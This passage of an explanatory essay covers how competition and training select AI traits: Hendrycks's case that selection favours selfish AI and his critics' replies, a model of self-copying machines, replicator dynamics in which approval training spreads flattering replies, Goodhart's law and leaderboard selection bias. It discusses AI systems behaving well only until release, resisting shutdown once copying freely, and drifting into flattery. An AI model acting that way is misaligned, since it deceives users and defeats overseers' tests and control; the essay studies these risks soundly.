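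This can happen even to a developer with perfect measures. The first founder might test her users' Spanish every month and know exactly how much they have learned, but knowing this would not bring in the money to pay for advertising. If she closes down rather than change the app, the market will still have changed the lessons people get.

Good teaching can also be profitable, because pupils who learn quickly may tell their friends, which advertises the product at little cost. This effect may or may not usually be large enough to protect users.

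In Alchian's article, the test of success was realised profit. Both Spanish companies could pass that test under the right conditions, even though only one of them teaches much Spanish. Alchian wrote that the economic system discovers success through "a blanketing shotgun process", meaning that many firms try many things and a few succeed. Admirers of markets sometimes include benefits to others in the meaning of "success". DBx (2019), in *Quotation of the Day 2753*, quotes Alchian's line and reads "success" as an arrangement that makes all parties to it better off and helps third parties to do better too.

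The traits that competition selects also depend on the buyer. Marginal Revolution considers consumer pressure on AI models relatively benign, but expects armed forces to value obedience to an extreme degree. Models selected for military buyers would follow orders, and the danger would come from the people giving those orders.

### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

In all these cases, people select products. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the same reasoning to AI systems that increasingly act on their own. He concluded that natural selection will tend to favour selfish systems and that humanity could lose control of its future to them.

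Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population must vary, they must pass on some of their traits, and they must differ in *fitness*, the rate at which a variant persists, spreads or gets copied relative to others. Where all three hold, evolution by natural selection follows. The conditions don't require DNA or living things, so they can apply to languages and car designs. Hendrycks needs two further premises to conclude that this process is dangerous, namely that the selection is strong and that selfish traits win.

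Systems vary because buyers want different things and companies build them in different ways. Hendrycks adds that a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than a single system, which gives people a reason to keep several kinds.

Retention seems equally well established, since developers copy models, adapt them and train new ones on the output of old ones. Even when they build a model from scratch, they tend to reuse earlier data and designs. Boudry and Friederich accept this but doubt that retention works as it does in animals. Engineers copy features between unrelated systems and redesign large parts at once, so AI lineages merge and change abruptly. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so most variation will probably come from engineers' deliberate changes, whereas biology relies on random errors.

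Any software company's sales figures show that some AI systems succeed more than others, and Hendrycks examines why they might. A system is more likely to succeed if it is useful, merely appears useful, or is hard to remove. If a company can switch one system off in a minute but has built another into its payroll, stock ordering and door locks, the second will probably still be running in five years, whether or not it has any wish to survive.

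The strength of selection is harder to judge. Hendrycks expects it to be high if there are many different systems, if they change quickly and if economic or military competition is fierce. A variant that grows 10% faster per generation than its rivals needs about 48 generations to go from 1% of a population to half of it, which takes 48 years if a generation is a yearly product release and two days if it is an hourly update. Today's commercial models are much closer to the first case, because people decide when to release them. Winter's objection applies here too, because companies that can afford to keep a mediocre product going for years are under weak selection, even if they appear to compete hard.

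Hendrycks also thinks competition has already been eroding safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules its makers could read. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves, perform far better and are much harder to understand, as one would expect if buyers reward performance more than transparency. This shows that people accepted a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish.

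### Whether selfish traits win

The last premise depends on what "selfish" means. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of Hendrycks's later textbook, AI Safety Book, defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, whether or not this is intended. Hendrycks considers a system often selfish in this sense when it takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed.

Hendrycks gives two arguments that such systems will do well. First, scruples reduce options. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding system can, plus a few other profitable things. Second, the usual sources of kindness in nature will be missing. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who may return the favour. Humans are not related to AI systems, and he thinks we would have little to offer in return to systems far more capable than we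 are.

The argument about scruples omits the damage from getting caught, which can be large for a company with a brand and a legal department. The argument about kindness assumes that AI systems would need a reason of their own to serve people. But spaniels are gentle because people bred them that way, not because their ancestors worked out that humans were useful trading partners.

Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, in which an AI agent is selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and potentially its reproduction, is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. Selection quite likely favours some products that are selfish in the broader sense, and the Spanish app with the streaks may be one of them, but people don't fear that such an app will seize power. AI that was selfish in the narrower sense would be frightening, but the claim that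 selection favours it needs far more support than the success of software that keeps users coming back.

### Developers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people have often killed dogs that bit them or kept those dogs from breeding. Knowing that the three conditions are met therefore isn't enough to predict whether a process will produce selfish creatures. We also have to know what decides which individuals reproduce.

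Natural selection has no foresight, whereas breeders and software developers look ahead at least a little. Boudry and Friederich treat this difference as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes evolving populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They think foresight is the dimension that matters most for AI. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are still domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition in the wild among slightly altered copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

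They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight. An army could similarly breed AI systems to kill, and those systems would be dangerous because they had the traits they were bred for.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He answers that people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices subject the systems to the same pressure. For example, a farmer who would prefer a gentle dog buys a fierce one if his neighbours have fierce dogs.

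Boudry and Friederich respond with two technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources per unit of energy, although critics once feared that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. These cases refute the idea that competition must make technology more dangerous, but they can't show that it usually makes technology safer. Cigarette makers, for example, competed hard for decades while their product continued to kill customers. Aviation also has the advantage that crashes are highly visible and people know which airline was involved.

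Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from planes and reactors. It has many more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known ways it can fail, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeders sometimes got surprises, such as poisonous potatoes. But people stop planting a poisonous potato once it makes somebody ill, while a developer would get no such warning about a trait that stays hidden during testing.

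Hendrycks thinks that selection by testing can favor products that pass the test without having the quality it is meant to measure. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during government tests meant to select for clean cars, then let emissions rise on the road. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could likewise behave well until its release.

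Boudry and Friederich find this nearly circular. A system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument can't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of systems while developers failed to notice and select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The objection is good against a system that schemes from the start, but weaker against a habit that arises by accident, does not show up in tests, and later brings in money. Such a habit needs no motive, just as the Volkswagen cars had none. Developers who relied on the tests would miss it, and customers might then spread it unknowingly.

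Like Darwin's pointer-keeper, developers can also foresee how their choices will affect some traits but not others. They might reject every version of an assistant that insults people but, without foreseeing it, slowly make the assistant more flattering by favoring versions that people return to.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, with some variation between the copies, and competed for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. Humans could no longer select the docile ones. Systems that resisted being switched off would leave more copies, and Boudry and Friederich expect this competition would eventually produce the selfish and power-hungry systems that Hendrycks describes. But they don't think escape from human control has to lead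 to blind selection, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. That might still be bad for humans, but natural selection would not be the cause.

### A market in which the machines make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) derive an alarming result from a model of an ordinary competitive economy, where machines help people produce things and none are hostile. Each firm uses one machine, made up of a unit of hardware and its software. The machine uses e units of electricity to produce f(e) units of output. The software contains a fixed number h. The first h units of output become new machines, and the rest become consumer goods.

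The model makes strong assumptions. Each machine installs a copy of its own software on the machines it makes, and people can't rewrite that software. But they control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine. Firms seek profit and take prices as given. Occasionally a copying error changes h slightly.

People are best off when h = 1, where each machine replaces itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods. Suppose that a machine's output is 1.5 units, with 1 used for its replacement and 0.5 for goods. A copying error then produces a machine with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 machines and 0.4 units of goods. If it and its descendants receive the same electricity as the others, their number grows almost elevenfold in 25 generations, while the number of ordinary machines stays the same.

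If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop altered machines from spreading. The price of machines with h above 1 can fall to zero, so owners lose money by making them and cut their electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can then be stable, meaning that no small group of altered machines can take it over. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the altered ones sell for the same price as the others, receive the same electricity and spread. In the only stable outcome, machines then make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

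The surprise is in the case between these two. Buyers see a signal equal to the number of machines that a given machine has made, plus a random error that is never larger than a. An ordinary machine makes exactly one, so a signal above 1 + a gives a cheat away. In the worst case for the cheat, owners scrap all the offspring whenever this happens. The average number of surviving offspring is then

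h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less. The altered software spreads if this number is greater than 1. The table works it out for a maximum error of 0.1, assuming that small errors are more likely than large ones and that the probability falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum.

| Machines made (h) | Chance of escaping notice | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
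| 1.005 | 99.9% | +0.4% |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 98.0% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | −8.1% |

Tiny cheats spread even though big ones die out. As h rises above 1, the gain in offspring grows in proportion to the excess, while the risk of discovery in this example grows with its square, so the gain is larger when the excess is small enough. Ely and Szentes show that this happens with any imperfect signal, however accurate. The only stable outcome is again an economy with no consumption.

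The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but not how soon it gets there. In the example, the most successful cheat doubles in number about every 140 generations. If the signal were ten times as accurate, it would double about every 14,000 generations. That many generations of factory robots might take longer than recorded history, but software that copies itself every minute would take about ten days.

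The proof depends heavily on some of its assumptions. The probability of an error has to fall smoothly to zero at the maximum. If all errors up to the maximum were equally likely and monitoring were accurate, buyers could catch even tiny cheats often enough to cancel their advantage, and the proof would fail. Buyers also see only the signal from the machine that made the one on sale, not the record of that machine's ancestors. With the errors in the table, a line of machines that made 1% too many for 400 generations would stand out clearly from the noise, and by then it would have grown only about sevenfold. Nobody in the model can wipe a machine and reinstall clean software, which is what most companies would do first.

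The model doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, who could fairly say that these machines are already half feral because people have given up control of how they reproduce and can only switch them off. But it does show that the ability to switch machines off, profit-seeking owners and very good inspection may not be enough once machines copy themselves.

### The premise in dispute

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about the last premise, that selfish traits win. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, pass on traits and differ in success. Stronger selection makes traits change faster, but it doesn't determine the direction of change. Breeders who want gentle dogs, for example, get them sooner if they select more strictly. The direction depends on whether the people who choose AI systems can see the selfish traits and have reason to reject them.

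Ely and Szentes address the first condition. In their model, a trait can spread because each instance of it is too small to see. The second condition can fail even when the trait is visible. Buyers will surely dislike some selfish traits, such as a tendency to lie to customers, but they may pay extra for others. A company that orders an assistant that never abandons a task, whatever the obstacle, is asking for something rather close to a system that resists being interrupted.

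## The mathematics that learning and competition share

Psychologists treated learning as a kind of selection long before chatbots existed. Edward Thorndike shut cats in a small box that opened when they pressed a bar or slid a latch, and gave them fish when they got out. According to *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, he concluded from the way their escape times declined that the cats had no sudden insight into the latch. Movements that worked automatically became more likely, and the others less likely. He called this the law of effect.

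The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the idea its broadest form in his 1981 article *Selection by Consequences*. He argued that natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes what an individual does, and a third process of the same kind shapes cultures. In each case, the consequences of past variants determine which ones become common, so nobody has to plan the result. Skinner thought this kind of causation occurred only in living things "or in machines made by living things" (quoted in *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*).

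The comparison can be loose. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* criticizes many formal accounts of learning as selection for relying on an analogy without connecting learning to evolution. It instead treats a reinforcer, such as food, as something that statistically predicts an animal's evolutionary success. On this account, an animal's rewards are also measures, and they can mislead it, as the sweetness of a fizzy drink does.

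### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations, expresses selection in a formula called the *replicator equation*:

dx_i/dt = x_i × (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of variant i, dx_i/dt is how fast that share changes, f_i is the variant's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of all the variants, weighted by their shares. A variant spreads if its fitness is above average, even if it is bad in absolute terms. Its share also changes faster if it is already common, because there is more of it to multiply.

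For the café assistant, the variants are the three styles of reply, and fitness is the approval rate. Flattering replies start with a 10% share and an approval rate of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.635 across all replies. Their share therefore initially grows at 0.10 × 0.165 = 0.0165, or 1.65 percentage points per unit of time. Softened replies gain 0.45 points and plain ones lose 2.1.

In a market, the variants are products, and fitness is the growth rate of their sales. Suppose one assistant has 80% of the market and its sales grow 5% a year, while a newcomer has 20% and grows 25%. Average growth is 9%. The larger assistant's share initially changes at a rate of 0.80 × (0.05 − 0.09) = −0.032, a fall of 3.2 percentage points a year, even though its sales are still growing.

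*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) explains that one equation can cover both cases because population shares and probabilities are interchangeable here. A random member of a population that is 10% flatterers is as likely to flatter as a single assistant that flatters 10% of the time.

If fitness in the market version of the equation just means the growth rate of sales, the equation is true of any market by arithmetic, and it explains nothing until somebody works out why some products' sales grow faster. In training, the developer has already settled what drives growth by choosing the reward.

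### A simple learner that follows the equation

Real learners try one action at a time, and they can be lucky or unlucky. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, asked when such a learner would still behave like an evolving population. They used a learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In the theory's simplest form, the learner takes an action and earns a payoff u between 0 and 1. The learner then moves that action's probability a fraction α × u of the way towards 1, where α is the step size, and shrinks every other probability by the same fraction.

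Suppose the café assistant learns this way with α = 0.01, and a thumbs-up pays 1 while a thumbs-down pays 0. When a flattering reply gets a thumbs-up, flattery's share rises from 10% to 10.9%. When a reply in another style gets one, flattery's share falls to 9.9%. A thumbs-down changes nothing. Successful flattery makes up 8% of all replies, and the other styles' successes make up 55.5%, so the average change in flattery's share per reply is

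0.08 × 0.009 − 0.555 × 0.001 = 0.000165

This is the step size times the 0.0165 from the replicator equation. The same relation holds for any payoffs, because the expected change in an action's probability simplifies to α × x_i × (u_i − ū), where ū is the average payoff.

The learner therefore follows the equation on average whatever the step size α, and small steps are needed only to remove the random error. If the steps are a hundred times smaller, the learner needs a hundred times as many replies to get equally far, but most of the random errors cancel out and the total error shrinks to about a tenth. As α approaches zero, the learner's path approaches the smooth curve.

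*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states this theorem for any fixed, finite period. The restriction matters because, given unlimited time, a learner with a fixed step size can still settle permanently on a bad reply, as Williams's two-action learner could. Börgers and Sarin also needed further conditions. When these don't hold, a second effect appears, which they call probability matching. The term usually means choosing options in proportion to how often they are rewarded, instead of always choosing the best one.

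Several other learning rules lead to the replicator equation. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) discusses a learner that adds up what each action would have earned and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of those totals. In continuous time, these probabilities follow the replicator equation. The economist Ianni found that the equation also describes, up to an error term, a rule that researchers had used to explain why people in experiments learn quickly at first and then more slowly.

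### How closely chatbot training follows it

Ordinary policy gradient, the method behind much chatbot training, only resembles the replicator equation. It changes preference scores, which a softmax then turns into shares. In the café example, one step changed the scores by −0.0210, +0.0045 and +0.0165 on average, and the replicator equation changes the shares by exactly these amounts. Bouteiller and colleagues point out this parallel for policy gradient in general.

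The difference matters because, under a softmax, a style's share changes at a rate equal to the share times the gap between its score's rate of change and the average rate across styles. If each score rose at the rate f_i − f̄, the shares would follow the replicator equation. Under ordinary policy gradient, each score rises at the rate x_i × (f_i − f̄), and the extra factor of x_i slows the growth of rare styles. Flattery's share initially grows by 0.26 points per unit of time instead of 1.65. Softened replies initially gain 0.42 points, more than flattery does, although users approve of them much less often.

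*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the harm this can do. A learner plays matching pennies, which it wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. It can also forfeit, which always loses. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the learner has almost stopped playing tails, and ordinary policy gradient is slow to bring tails back. Its shortfall, compared with playing tails throughout, grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, stayed roughly constant however long the game lasted.

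*Natural policy gradient* removes the extra factor. Ordinary gradient ascent moves in the direction that increases reward most for a given change in the parameters. The natural version does the same for a given change in the policy's probabilities. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, for a fixed list of options and in the limit of very small steps, this reproduces the replicator equation exactly. Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) fits natural selection and most learning algorithms into one general formula. In his terms, the two kinds of policy gradient have the same force (the slope of performance) but different metrics, which convert that slope into movement.

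In simple cases the two methods reach nearly the same result. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that ordinary softmax policy gradient, in an idealised form without sampling, drives the probability of every option with less than the top reward towards zero. But policy gradient treats ties differently from the replicator equation. Suppose two flattering phrases are equally popular and one starts out four times as common. The replicator equation keeps the ratio at four to one, while ordinary policy gradient keeps widening it. A model's chance early preference for one phrase can therefore grow even when both earn the same reward.

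*Rate or Fate?* describes GRPO, the method that scores replies against others in the same group, as pure replicator-type selection, provided the program that checks the answers makes no mistakes. The paper also shows that small updates with a penalty for changing the probabilities too much approach the replicator equation.

All these results treat replies as separate items on a list. A language model generates all its replies from the same parameters, so none of the results describes chatbot training exactly.

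### Ten rounds with the café assistant

Rejection fine-tuning comes closest to the version of the replicator equation that proceeds in separate rounds. Each round multiplies every style's share by its approval rate, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. Frank shows that updating beliefs by Bayes' rule fits the same scheme, where the variants are hypotheses and the fittest are those that best predicted the evidence.

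The table follows the café assistant through ten rounds.

| Rounds completed | Plain | Softened | Flattering | Average approval | Average worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.635 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 56.7% | 30.7% | 12.6% | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 40.8% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 0.673 | 0.526 |
| 10 | 19.7% | 21.9% | 58.3% | 0.728 | 0.386 |

Approval has risen by about 15%, but worth has fallen by about 38%. The developer would see only the approval column, which looks like steady progress.

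The mix of replies changes gradually. Each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to plain replies by 0.80/0.60, or 4/3. Flattering replies start out one-sixth as common as plain ones and overtake them in the seventh round.

### Why the worth of a reply falls

The replicator equation describes the shares of variants. A formula by George Price, who hoped for a general theory of selection, describes what happens to the average of any trait, including traits that nobody scores. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. With average fitness written out, as in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, it becomes

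Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(f × Δz)/f̄

Here z is the trait, such as a reply's worth to the user, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Cov(f, z) is the *covariance* of fitness and the trait, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance is positive if fitter variants tend to have more of the trait and negative if they tend to have less. E is an average over the variants, and Δz is any change in the trait within a variant. In the café example, Δz is zero because a flattering reply is worth 0.2 in every round.

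The first term follows from the rule for shares. After one round, each share is x_i × f_i/f̄, so the new average of the trait z is the old average of f × z, divided by f̄. Subtracting the old average of z leaves the covariance of f and z, divided by f̄.

In the first round, the average product of approval and worth is 0.385, and the product of their averages is 0.635 × 0.620 = 0.3937. The covariance is therefore −0.0087. Dividing it by average approval gives −0.014, which is the change in average worth from 0.620 to 0.606.

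Approval's covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative, so average approval never falls in this process as long as each style's approval rate stays the same. Average worth can rise or fall. If café owners saw through flattery and approved of only 55% of flattering replies, the covariance between approval and worth would be +0.0018, and the same training procedure would raise average worth by about 0.003 in the first round.

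Variance also determines how fast average approval rises. The increase is 0.006 in the first round, 0.010 in the eleventh, when the styles are well mixed, and only 0.002 in the twenty-first, when nearly all the replies are flattering. Someone who judged the danger from the first few rounds would underestimate it.

Matthijs van Veelen and other critics consider Price's equation correct but empty. Gardner reports that they compare it to the answer of a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, says "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. Although he agrees that the equation doesn't predict what will happen in any particular case, he thinks it is useful because it defines selection.

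A developer can't use the equation alone to find out whether approval and worth conflict, because calculating the −0.0087 required the column of worths, which a real developer doesn't have. But the equation does identify the covariance as the number to estimate. A developer could have experts judge the worth of a few hundred replies and compare those judgements with the thumbs-ups. It would have to repeat this as the mix of replies changes, because the covariance changes too.

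The second term allows the equation to cover training and competition together. Suppose two assistants each have half the market, and the average reply is worth 0.7 to users from one and 0.5 from the other. Users notice the difference, and the better assistant's share rises to 55%. That shift alone raises the average value of a reply across the market by 0.01. Meanwhile, both companies train on approval, which makes each product's replies worth 0.014 less. The average reply ends up worth 0.004 less to users, even though the market has moved towards the better product. Gardner describes a similar method in biology, which divides selection into a part that acts between groups and a part that acts within them.

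### Rivals

In the café example, users approved of 80% of flattering replies, however common flattery became. In a market, though, a product's success usually depends on what its rivals do. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard example of hawks and doves. Two doves share a resource and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, so the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks fight and get −1 each.

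If doves are companies that advertise modestly and hawks are ones that advertise aggressively, a single hawk among doves does very well and others copy it. The mix settles when half the companies are hawks, and the average payoff is then 0.5, down from 1 when every company was a dove. Selection cannot lower average fitness when fitness is fixed, but it can halve it when fitness depends on rivals, so competition can leave the companies worse off even by their own measure.

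Competition can also keep strategies from settling. In rock-paper-scissors, when one option becomes popular, the option that beats it does better, so under the replicator equation the share of each option rises and falls in a cycle. When the shares change in steps of ordinary size instead of continuously, the cycle widens. Garrido-Merchán ran two learners that started near the balanced mix, and after 2,000 steps they were much further from it. He warns that such a run can look finished because average scores stay flat while the strategies keep changing.

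Chatbot training mostly avoids this while the reward model stays fixed. It can return if developers keep collecting comparisons between the model's latest replies, because a reply's score then depends on the model's other recent replies.

### New variants

In the replicator equation, a variant grows in proportion to its current share, so a variant with a share of zero stays at zero, like a reply that a model never tries. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) studies a family of equations without this limit. In one of them, an absent strategy starts to spread as soon as it would do better than average. This equation may suit markets better, since companies launch, with some foresight, products that nobody has sold before.

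Training can include a weaker source of variety, which can preserve the listed styles but can't add new ones. Garrido-Merchán describes a version of the equation with an added term that acts like mutation and pushes all the shares back towards equality, with a strength set by a parameter called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the café assistant would settle at about 10% plain, 16% softened and 74% flattering replies, whereas pure selection would leave only flattering ones. Each style's final share is proportional to exp(approval/temperature), the same formula that Karwowski and colleagues use to define optimisation pressure.

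### Noise

Following the replicator equation closely makes training noisier. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) compares updates based on sampled actions. A method that imitates the replicator equation has to weight each sampled action by one over its probability, so an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled gets a weight of 10,000. In ordinary policy gradient, an extra factor that holds back rare actions cancels this weight. Ordinary policy gradient is therefore slower to revive a neglected action, but its updates are steadier.

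A developer can also reduce noise by sampling more replies. A market with a dozen companies can't do this, and one lawsuit may affect a company's growth more than the quality of its product does. Gardner notes that biologists often define fitness as expected success, which removes chance from the calculation. The last of Alchian's coin-tossing Parisians were far fitter than the rest when judged by actual results, but their expected fitness was the same.

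### Speed

A developer chooses the step size and can run thousands of updates before releasing a model. Customers judge only the finished product, and many take months to switch. Selection within a product can therefore be nearly complete before selection between products has had much effect.

In the example of the two companies, one round of training lowered each product's worth by 0.014, while customers' switching raised the average by 0.01. If each product instead lost about 0.23, as the café assistant did in ten rounds, moving every user of the worse product to the better one would raise the average by only 0.1. In this example, competition could protect users only if the prospect of losing them changed what the companies trained for.

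## Why a measure under pressure separates from its goal

In the café example, training lowered the worth of replies from the first round because approval and worth were opposed in the invented numbers. Real measures usually match their goals better at first. A school adopts an exam, or a company adopts a satisfaction rating, because high scores and good results have gone together in the past. The question is why they stop going together once somebody pushes the scores up.

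### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s British officials relied on a fairly steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held. When they tried to use it to control the growth of money, the relationship broke down. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart concluded, in a line that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody puts pressure on them "for control purposes". This became known as *Goodhart's law*, which later writers shortened to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

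The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same decade, from studying how governments evaluate social programmes. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Campbell thought achievement tests could indicate how much students had learned when teachers aimed at general competence, but that aiming at the scores made the tests less informative and the teaching worse.

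### Four ways to lose the connection

Neither law explains why a measure under pressure separates from its goal. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates *regressional* Goodhart with a basketball coach who picks players by height. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly. The tallest applicant is probably better than average, but by less than his height suggests, because the coach did not select for speed or aim.

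The correlation between a measure and its goal may also hold only within the usual range, a problem called *extremal* Goodhart. A basketball coach who could pick anyone in history and chose by height alone would pick Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a chatbot version. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

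*Causal* Goodhart happens when somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as the coach would by handing out thick-soled shoes. Answer length can fail in the same way, because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, the people or systems being measured manipulate the measure, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings.

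### The best of 27

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Then

expected goal = average goal + (score − average score) × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the goal and the error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a competitor who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. A higher score still means a better competitor. Regressional Goodhart therefore leads to disappointment but, with errors like these, never to actual decline.

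Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that began in 2023, shows how much a high score can disappoint. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants of a model and publishing only the best. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. It found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

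If all 27 variants are equally good, their scores still differ by luck, because only a limited number of people vote. Each variant has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard deviations above its true strength. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977^27, or about 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one exceeds that. On average, the highest-scoring variant scores 2.00 standard deviations above its true strength.

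| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

To see how many points this might be, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high.

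In its rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points from 27 tests. The two estimates could both be right, because the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate. Even a 10-point gain could move a model up a place or two where four models are within 17 points of each other.

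LMArena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise. LMArena makes a better objection to a simulation in the paper, pointing out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how widely the scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

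LMArena answers the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, under a policy public since March 2024, and that big laboratories submit more because they build more. It adds that helping developers find their best model is good. Variants do differ in strength. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds independent variation of the same size. Scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the best of 27 scores is about 28 points above average. Half of that lead reflects real strength, and the other half is luck, which new votes gradually dilute. For models from large batches of tests, the operators promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

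If a variant pleases voters without being more useful, new votes won't correct its score. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge.

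The figure of two standard deviations also assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently. But related variants tend to miss the same questions on a fixed test. Yang and Chen calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) that 27 related variants may therefore need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 claims from a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that one model beats the next. For 391 of them, the gap was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested any hidden variants.

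### What the score leaves out

Luck alone can't explain why optimizing a measure would make things worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one explanation: a score usually covers only some of the things people care about, and those things compete for limited resources.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community wellbeing equally, so the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The designer can't easily measure diversity or wellbeing, so the score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement quality but plenty of diversity and wellbeing.

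| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
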